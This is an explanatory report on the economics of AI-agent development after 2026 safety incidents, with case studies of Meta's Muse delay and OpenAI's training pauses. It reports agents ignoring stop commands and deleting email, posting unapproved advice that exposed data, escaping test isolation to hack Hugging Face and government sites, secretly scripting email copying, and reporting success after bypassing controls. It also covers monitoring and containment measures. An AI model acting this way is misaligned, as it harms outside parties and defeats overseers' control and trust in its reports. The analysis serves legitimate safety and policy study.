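# Why technology companies keep investing in AI agents after safety incidents

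## The choice a company faces after an agent incident

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Most well-known agents appeared in 2024 and 2025, including programs that write and run code, browsers that carry out errands for the user, and office software that handles routine work for a business. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted data, exposed private records and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The companies that build and use agents mostly kept investing afterwards, though some paused part of their work.

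That pattern has a fairly simple, though incomplete, economic explanation. A company that slows down bears nearly all of the cost itself, but if it carries on and something goes wrong, other people may bear much of the damage.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, that an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on its output. For example, a person might run malicious code that a chatbot wrote.

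Staufer and colleagues included a product in the index only if it could work with little supervision, pursue a broad objective by breaking it into smaller ones, change things in the world through its tools, and handle vague instructions. In practice, a product needed write access to a computer and the ability to use a tool at least three times without human help. These requirements are modest, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, cautions that most agents are not fully autonomous. The word "agent" covers both a coding assistant that asks before each change and a system left running overnight.

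Customers pay for autonomy because a business saves little if an employee has to read and approve every step. The more an agent can do unattended, the more it is worth. But leaving an agent unattended also removes the person who would have caught its mistakes. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, thinks serious trouble is unlikely while a person is chatting with an agent. He thinks it is much more likely once the person gives the agent a long, difficult task and walks away.

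An agent's error can spread quickly and go unnoticed. An agent builds each action on the last, so a wrong first step can lead to a series of wrong repairs, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata explains in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Each additional system that a company connects to the agent increases the damage one mistake can do. Participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine, so a manager who relies on those reports may miss the problem. In the best-known case of delayed detection, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11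 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### Three kinds of incident

An agent incident is an event in which an agent takes a harmful or unauthorised action that its operator did not intend. In October 2026 the US government adopted a narrower definition in joint advice to developers from its standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker induces by feeding the agent hidden instructions, because they count those actions as instructed. The exclusion matters less to a company deciding what to do next, because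 it can lose data in either case.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. An episode that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November comes close to this definition. One of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, Hindustan Times reports.

The agencies' definition covers incidents during development, evaluation or use, whether or not they affect an outsider. Sorting incidents by where the agent was working is useful for the company's decision, because that largely determines who bears the consequences.

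Some incidents happen while a developer, the company that builds the model, is testing or training it. TechTarget lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 21 July and 5 August 2026 in which models under test got into the systems of other organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. His own tally of incidents is above 80, but his company sells security services, so the smaller number is safer to use because it rests on the developers' own admissions.

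Other incidents happen inside a company that uses agents for its own work. Such a company is called a deployer, whether or not it built the underlying model. For example, a coding agent might delete a database, or an agent with access to internal files might show them to employees who aren't authorised to see them. The company that took the risk suffers most of the loss, although its customers share the loss when the records are about them. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies published 30 pages of advice for deployers on adopting agents, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarises in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

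In other incidents, the agent is a product, and a customer who gave it access to files or accounts loses them. The seller loses whatever it refunds, pays in damages or forfeits in later sales. Evgeny Zaretskov, security chief of the software company SOFTSWISS, argued in ITPro that accountability stays with the business that selected the system, connected it and decided what authority to give it. If courts and contracts follow that view, developers will bear a small part of this kind of harm.

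### What a company can do next

In rough order of cost, the company can:

- carry on, perhaps with an apology, and change nothing in how the agent works;
- patch the fault and carry on, which takes engineers' time but rarely interrupts sales;
- restrict access, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete files, or by offering the strongest model only to vetted customers;
- pause one activity (training, testing, internal use or release) while everything else continues;
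- cancel a release and write off some of the money already spent on it;
- leave the business.

A company can pause the training of its next model or the sale of a current product, and the two decisions can look alike in a headline. Pausing sales costs money from the first day. A developer that pauses training can keep selling its current model, so its revenue does not fall until the next model arrives late.

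Official advice combines patching with pausing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise a developer to shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, check that its repaired controls would have caught the incident, record the remaining risk, and resume only when its leadership is satisfied with that risk. The ten practices are voluntary, and none deals with giving up a product. The developer's leadership, which has a product to ship, still decides how much risk is acceptable.

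In 2026, companies commonly carried on after agent incidents, at least at the level of the whole company. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) describes a week in September when a researcher traced intrusions at a government agency and other organisations to a swarm of agents, at least two of them OpenAI's. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Xiaomi released new models that same week. Companies plan launches well ahead, so the timing is weaker evidence of this than it seems, but they didn't postpone enough launches to make the week look unusual.

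### What is at stake

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres for AI, are spending the most. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware put their combined planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. That total had barely changed by late October, when the companies' guidance added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Chang (2026) writes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the 2026 level is nearly three times that of two years earlier.

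| Planned capital spending for 2026, $bn | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Meta raised the bottom of its range between the July and October figures, when most of the summer's incidents became public. Microsoft cut $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, a reason unrelated to safety. This evidence is suggestive but crude, because the money pays for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing as well as agents, and a company cannot quickly cancel a half-finished building.

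It often cannot cancel the contracts either. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September for computing capacity, energy and other supplies. Contracts for computing capacity run for years, and the buyer owes most of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. A company with such contracts saves little by pausing, because it loses the revenue and still has to pay most of its bills.

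Demand is another reason for management to hurry. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a survey of 180 senior technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut their AI budget. However, the interviews took place in May, June and July, and nearly all of the executives answered before they could have read about the summer's break-ins, so the survey doesn't show how buyers reacted to them.

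### A simple decision rule

Suppose a developer has had an incident and is deciding whether to delay its next release while it looks for the cause. Delay costs it the profit it would have earned in the meantime (the margin, M) and the later profit from customers who switch permanently to a rival (L). But delay also lowers the probability of some serious harm by d, where the size of the harm is H dollars. If the probability falls from 15% to 5%, d is 0.1.

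The harm that delay prevents, on average, is d × H. But the company does not gain all of that, because it would not have paid for all of the damage. It gains only its own share, λ, which is the fraction of the total cost that would have fallen on it through lawsuits, fines, repairs and lost reputation. A company that cares only about its own profit therefore delays only if

λ × d × H > M + L

In an invented example where the two sides differ, M is $1 billion, L is $2 billion, H is $50 billion, d is 0.1 and λ is 0.3. Delay would benefit the company by 0.3 × 0.1 × $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, but would cost it $3 billion, so it continues.

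Delay would leave society as a whole about $4 billion better off. It would prevent $5 billion of harm on average and cost society about $1 billion. The $2 billion that the company would lose to rivals is mostly not a cost to society, because other companies would earn it instead. The company still has a good commercial reason not to delay. It would do so voluntarily only if its share of the harm were above 0.6, which is (M + L) / (d × H).

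The disagreement holds across a tenfold range of d. With everything else fixed, society gains from delay once d exceeds 0.02, but the company gains only once d exceeds 0.2. Between those values, a well-informed and perfectly rational company releases the product even though society as a whole would be better off waiting.

The same arithmetic suggests why "patch and carry on" is such a common response. Suppose a patch costs $0.1 billion and lowers the probability of harm by 0.04. That reduction is worth $0.6 billion to the company, so it patches at once. Delay could then remove only the remaining 0.06, which would be worth $0.9 billion to the company but cost it $3 billion. For society, removing that 0.06 would be worth $3 billion and cost $1 billion. A company can therefore respond sincerely and quickly, fix what it found, and still stop well short of what would be best for everybody.

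The size of L depends on what rivals can do. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient but that the world does not work that way. He called the moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity" (quoted in Fitzgerald). Anyone who believes this will put L very high. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the same week that demand still exceeds supply, which is some reason to put L lower. If rivals are also short of capacity, they cannot take on every customer that a pausing company turns away.

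### Where the rule falls short

Nobody knows d or H well. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Developers know more than they publish, but they would still have to estimate how often something will happen that has happened only a few times, and how much of the danger a month of extra work would remove. In the example, raising the estimate of d from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the result from a clear "continue" to break-even. M and L are uncertain too, but a finance department can at least start from last quarter's sales, so its estimates probably have more influence on the decision.

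H is really a range of possible outcomes, a few of them enormous, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Its share λ of the harm therefore shrinks as the harm grows, which weakens its motive for caution where the stakes are highest.

A company's decisions also depend on the incentives of individual managers. A manager who delays a launch has to explain a missed target this quarter, but nobody's record shows an accident that the delay prevented. Managers may also pursue growth that investors do not want. Amazon and Alphabet both said in October that they would spend more in 2027. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, which PYMNTS cites, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The survey suggests that managers' decisions can differ from the company's interest, but it does not show that shareholders would choose more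 safety, because these investors are worried about returns, not rogue agents.

Delay may also withhold benefits from customers. M includes the company's lost earnings, but not what customers would have gained beyond the price they paid. Staufer and colleagues mention that agents have contributed to research in the life sciences, chemistry and materials, and cite a McKinsey estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030. They warn, however, that such claims are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. In the invented example, the withheld benefits would have to exceed $4 billion for delay to leave society worse off. That is possible for a product that many people depend on, but hard to believe when customers are waiting a few weeks for a slightly better version of an existing product.

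A more awkward problem is that some of the harm that delay seems to prevent will still happen if customers switch to a rival whose agent is just as prone to error. In the example, delay only breaks even for society once four-fifths of the harm moves to rivals. A company is making this argument when it says its restraint would achieve nothing because others would fill the gap. The argument is self-serving and may still be correct, but it applies only to a company that waits alone. If the rivals waited too, L would disappear and the company in the example would delay at any λ above 0.2.

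## Meta: from an internal data exposure to a personal agent for millions

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, waited alone. In 2026 it held back a personal agent called Muse for about five months, citing safety and security, and didn't ask its rivals to do the same. It had agent incidents before and during the delay, and kept investing heavily throughout. Under the decision rule, a company that cares only about profit waits alone when waiting costs it little, so it matters how much the delay cost Meta and what the delay achieved.

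### The incidents

In February Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, described on X how an agent had deleted her own emails. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Meta did not build, and had told it to ask before acting. It deleted messages anyway and ignored her commands to stop, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. This is hard to blame on a naive user, because Yue works on AI safety and her instruction was clear.

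The more serious incident happened inside the company in March. A Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a staff forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could access systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the event Sev 1, its second-highest level of severity. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that Meta had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

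The agent gave bad advice, and a second employee opened the systems by acting on it. A chatbot would have given its answer to the engineer, who might have spotted the mistake, but the agent published its answer without that check. The post was labeled as AI-generated and the second employee still followed it, so the label was not much of a safeguard.

In the same weeks, Meta bought Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The purchase shows that Meta was already investing in agents that interact with each other as well as with their owners, though the timing doesn't show that managers weighed the exposure and dismissed it.

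Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in July that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. A testing contractor was blamed. Unlike the internal data exposure, this incident affected a company that had no part in Meta's plans for agents.

Meta also had smaller failures. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports that major technical and security incidents inside the company rose 40% in a year, and that the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%. It attributes this to a surge in AI-assisted coding and to problems caused by agents, but doesn't separate the two or give a starting number, so the agents' contribution could be large or small. Still, Meta bears nearly all of the repair cost,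 so it has a strong reason to reduce incidents of this kind, whatever it thinks about the others.

### What the delay changed

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company delayed Muse's release in April to make the product more secure. He said the extra work allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar we needed to" before its public release. Zuckerberg gave a similar account to the journalist Joanna Stern in September. He recalled having a version that was "quite good" a few months earlier and holding it back to get privacy and security right, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*.

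Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on Tuesday 8 September. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported the launch that day. A later Associated Press story, which the Texas broadcaster KSAT carried in October, puts the launch in August, but this looks like a mistake.

Muse connects to a person's email, calendar, payment, health and shopping apps and works towards a goal after the person has closed the app. It can book travel, fill in forms or negotiate the price of a car. In Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company describes several protections:

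- Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, which other users' agents cannot reach.
- A separate agent called the Sentinel has to approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed.
- Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.
- Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and the user can inspect a record of what it has done and plans to do.

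SiliconANGLE reports that Tarek Sheasha, a vice president in Meta's AI division, wrote in a blog post that the design keeps trusted data separate from both the internet and the part of the agent that acts.

These protections are relevant to Yue's case because Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Reuters. Yue's only protection had been an instruction that the agent could disregard, whereas the Sentinel is a check outside the agent and should still work when the agent misunderstands or ignores its user. A deletion in a connected mailbox would have to pass through the Sentinel. However, Meta gives sending and buying as examples of actions that need permission and does not mention deleting.

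It is unclear which of these protections the delay produced. Meta does not mention the delay in its announcement. Shah and Zuckerberg said the company spent the months on security and privacy, but in these remarks neither named a protection that the April version lacked or a test that it had failed. Meta may have built the Sentinel in that time, or it may have repaired faults in a design that already had one. The product may also not have been good enough in April. Zuckerberg's complaint in July about slow progress fits that explanation, and a company that is late for ordinary reasons would rather talk about safety. Both explanations could be partly true.

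Some problems remained after the delay. In posts that Reuters saw in launch week, Meta employees who were testing Muse reported serious security flaws. In one case, an agent exposed a person's private iCloud photos after it was asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Another employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, and found that it stopped checking after about 15 minutes and didn't report other errors. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about these cases. These few posts don't show how often Muse fails, and testers are supposed to find faults. But Meta had seen such reports by the time it released the product, or within days at the latest.

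Meta also chose to launch before it had finished its strongest privacy protection. Later in the year it plans to offer a version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read the contents. The "minimum bar" for launch was therefore lower than the standard Meta had already set itself. This is normal for a software company, but it is less reassuring when the software can read users' email.

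### Ten million accounts and a negative cash flow

By 21 October, when Meta reported its third-quarter results, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. Zuckerberg told analysts that about a quarter of them use it on any given day. He said this rate was more than twice what Threads, Meta's rival to X, had at the start, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Muse therefore had roughly 2.5 million daily users after six weeks. Shopping was the most common use.

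Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. Almost all of it came from advertising. Capital spending of $34.9 billion exceeded the cash the business generated, so free cash flow, the money left after investment, was negative. The table's figures for earlier quarters come from Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

| $bn | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
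|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 19.4 | 31 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was not short of money. Its capital spending was below the $41 billion that investors had expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. Meta said on the same day that it would keep investing "aggressively" after 2026, so slow construction that quarter is a likelier explanation than caution about agents.

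Muse is expensive to run. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which he said would allow it to become profitable once its revenue had grown. *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a market commentary reposted by Freedom Bunker, reports that Susan Li, the finance chief, still expects total serving costs to rise. The two forecasts are compatible. If the cost per user falls to a tenth, total costs will return to today's level once Muse has 100 million equally active users, and Meta is building capacity for more than a billion over the next few years.

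On the call, Zuckerberg said that Muse was entering a new phase and that Meta needed to increase the number of users, grow revenue and reduce computing costs. He did not list safety among these needs. In her written outlook, Li warned about legal and regulatory matters, but her example was lawsuits over young users, not agents.

The absence of agent safety from Meta's list of business goals is better evidence of what Meta thinks investors want to hear than of how much work it is doing on safety. Executives use these calls to discuss money, and even a large legal penalty can go unmentioned. Hours before the call, a judge had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy, and TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that nobody on the call addressed it.

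Investors did like Muse. On launch day Meta's shares were down about 6.4% for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*. By about 24 September they were up more than 13% for the year, a rise of roughly a fifth in just over two weeks. September was the shares' best month since 2022, according to Ekonomist's *Gelirleri yüzde 26 arttı, hisseleri coştu* (2026), citing CNBC, and Muse's success contributed to the gain. By the close on 21 October the shares were up only 5.7% for the year.

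The rise in Meta's share price does not show that the incidents cost the company nothing. The price may have responded to Meta's settlement in August of a large case over teenagers' mental health, its announcement of new devices in September, and movements in the rest of the market. The incidents of March and August were also public before the rise began, so investors may already have allowed for them. A share price reflects only the costs that shareholders expect to bear, so it need not fall when an agent harms somebody who never receives compensation.

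### Whether a useful agent is worth its errors

Meta's best defence for releasing an imperfect agent is that it is useful. It takes over chores that people dislike and would have to keep doing themselves if the release were delayed. In an August essay quoted by ABC News, Zuckerberg promised an agent that would work around the clock to improve its owner's health, career and finances. Critics called the essay fantastical, but a Meta employee gave more modest evidence of the agent's usefulness, writing that Muse had been so helpful with a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". The known errors had done little damage. An expert lost some email, and for two hours some employees had access to data that they apparently did not look at. Using Muse is optional, and users can disconnect an app at any time.

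The usage figures lend this some support. Opening a free account is only weak evidence, because people may do it out of curiosity. Daily use is better evidence, since 2.5 million people presumably wouldn't keep returning to an agent that wasted their time. But users can only judge the errors they notice. Somebody who asks Muse to watch for concert tickets and hears nothing may assume that none appeared, even if Muse missed them.

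The claim that the errors did little damage is weaker than it looks. In March the damage depended on what unauthorised employees did during those two hours, and by Meta's account they did nothing bad. The same mistake could have done serious damage if one of them had been malicious. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classifies the exposure as a harm to privacy whether or not anybody exploited it. Software generated that classification, so it has little authority, but many people would agree with it if the data were theirs.

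Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whether errors hit users one at a time or all at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that Muse is worth $10 a month to each of 10 million people. A five-month delay costs them at most $500 million in benefits, and actually less because users sign up gradually. If a typical error costs one user $200, the delay has to prevent 2.5 million errors to be worthwhile. That seems like a lot, and on these assumptions Meta should have launched in April.

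Suppose that a single flaw could expose everybody's mail and payment records, at a cost of $1,000 a person. The harm would be $10 billion, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of such a breach by five percentage points. Separate virtual machines make this less likely, because an intruder in one user's machine cannot simply move to the next. It could still happen, though, because every copy of Muse runs the same software and has the same faults. The case for the delay therefore rests mainly on the risk of a type of accident that had not happened, and we can't infer much about that risk from the small size of the errors so far.

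The total harm also depends on the number of users. An error that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year would harm 100 people among 10 million users and 10,000 among a billion. The benefits would grow in proportion, but the people harmed might not be the ones who benefit.

A Muse user gets the convenience and accepts most of the risk to their own data, which is a fair exchange if they understand it. But an inbox also contains other people's messages. The photos of a child's birthday party presumably showed other people's children, whose parents had not agreed to let an agent look through them. Correspondents, guests and relatives get very little from Muse and cannot adjust its settings. Some businesses restrict the agent's access because of security concerns, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026), but a friend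 who once emailed a Muse user has no way to do so.

Meta charges heavy users subscription fees of $20 or $100 a month, and it plans to charge businesses for sales that Muse arranges. It can also train its models on users' conversations unless they opt out. Meta has arranged for purchases through Link, Stripe's payment service, to come with free returns and protection for lost or damaged goods. In its announcement, it offers no comparable protection for more serious errors, such as a leaked photo or a deleted inbox.

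The New Mexico penalty shows that a privacy failure can eventually be very expensive for the company responsible. It concerns the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The scandal broke in 2018, the judge ruled in 2026, and Meta plans to appeal. A penalty that comes eight years later, if at all, will have little influence on a manager deciding on a launch this autumn.

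### Zuckerberg's case for slowing down alone

On 15 September, a week after the launch, Zuckerberg cited the delay in the debate over whether AI companies should slow down together. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), an article in Telugu, reproduces his post in English. He wrote that every company has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely. He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind. Companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, he wrote. He said Meta had delayed Muse because this was right for people and for Meta, and had not called on everybody else to go first.

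He also urged other companies to bring in independent evaluators and to commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement" (using AI to build ever better AI). He has agreed with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that market pressure will hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

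Zuckerberg's argument is partly plausible. The businesses that restrict Muse are applying the pressure he describes, and Meta has a commercial reason to satisfy them. But customers can only punish a company for harm that reaches them. The company that Meta's model hacked in August was a bystander, so the hack gave Muse users no reason to leave. An agent can also do what its owner wants and still harm someone else, for instance by sharing a friend's private message. Liability is supposed to cover such cases, and in the decision rule it is part of λ, the share of the harm that falls on the company. His argument holds only if that share is large, and he gave no reason to think it is.

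His commitment on computing power might slow the development of more capable models, but it does not make a personal agent more careful with an inbox, and serving more people puts more inboxes at risk. Meta also gives up little by making the commitment, because it earns its money by serving people.

The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes wait without a law or an agreement. But Meta gave up little by waiting. Muse was going to lose money at first, so five months without it probably saved Meta some computing costs, and M in the decision rule was close to zero or even negative. The main risk was L, the chance that customers would settle on a rival's agent in the meantime. That may have worried Zuckerberg, who expects Muse to become more valuable as more people and businesses join. But the 10 million accounts suggest that Meta lost few customers for good.

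Pausing would be harder now than before the launch, because it would interrupt a service that 2.5 million people use every day and leave Meta with less to show for capital spending of at least $135 billion this year. Jesse Cohen, an analyst at Investing.com, told Global News that the market had stopped punishing Meta for its spending and begun "rewarding it for having a compelling product story". If Muse has a serious incident, Meta will have to decide whether to pause the service, and its conduct in the five months before the launch is a poor guide to that decision.

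## OpenAI: two training pauses, a cancelled release and continued sales

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had its most serious incident in July 2026. Over the next three months, it paused training of its most advanced models twice and cancelled a release planned for October. But it kept selling its existing products throughout, and between the two pauses it launched its most capable model so far.

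Most of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. Developers rely on RL to make agents good at long tasks. The main models in this account are GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol and Luna are cheaper models in the same family.

| 2026 | What stopped | What went on |
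|---|---|---|
| From July | RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Sales of existing models |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that lacked new security controls | Astra work that had them |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and testing |
| 3 September | General access to Astra's strongest cyber functions | Launch of GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT; launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September) and GPT-6.1 Sol (end of month); reported fundraising |
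| 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models from the same base |

The middle column consists mostly of research. Customers missed out on only two things, Astra's strongest cyber functions and GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the first pause

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could break into computer systems, running them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models and studied the agents' records with OpenAI's cooperation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name.

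None of these agents was on sale. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had left off the usual safeguards because it expected the test environment to contain the models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its released products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, halting ChatGPT sales would have cost a lot of money without reducing this danger. OpenAI had a good reason to limit its pause to research.

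OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited use fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that before the attack it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training and testing with tools had no such monitoring.

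OpenAI then required monitoring of all RL training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. Automated checks look for signs of trouble while the model works and pass suspicious cases to more thorough checks. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

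The largest RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. At a briefing ten days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This urgency corresponds to a large L, the loss to rivals, in the decision rule. OpenAI paused although it believed it was in a race, but that belief also gave it a reason to keep the pause short.

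### The September escape and the second pause

About three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training reached the internet again. OpenAI had given it a search task to complete offline. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent contacted a public chatbot and sent it 18 questions, four of them about other ways to reach the web. This did far less damage than the July attack, but it showed that OpenAI had been wrong to assume the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI had made that assumption in its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe.

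Detection had improved since July, when OpenAI took about a week to notice suspicious activity. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer had it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it themselves. They did so about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. An escape onto the internet surely should count as a breach of a critical boundary. If it did, OpenAI took about five times as long to stop the run as its August rule allowed.

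OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. According to the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI also said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, so NDTV probably left the zero out of its date.

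The wider pause may have been even shorter than 11 days. OpenAI wrote in its first report that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that decision to Friday 25 September. If Condon is right, most of the work stopped for about six days.

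A few hours before it announced the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed that attempt when Condon wrote.

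Condon links the pause to these incidents, but OpenAI attributed it to the September escape. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible because the measures it took during the pause all concerned containment in training. Shortly before the pause, the company also had to warn federal agencies about its agents, which may have made a wider pause easier to agree on.

The government sites were a small share of those affected. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Some of these cases were trivial and not all were break-ins, but agents did break into a volunteer-run service for Ruby programmers, a German coding forum and Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents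 had posted images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its own research environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside, and OpenAI fixed them and tightened network security. It now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web. The company said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a separate review, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

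### Why OpenAI released one Astra and held back the next

A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the framework's Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help;
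- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when it has only a general goal to work from.

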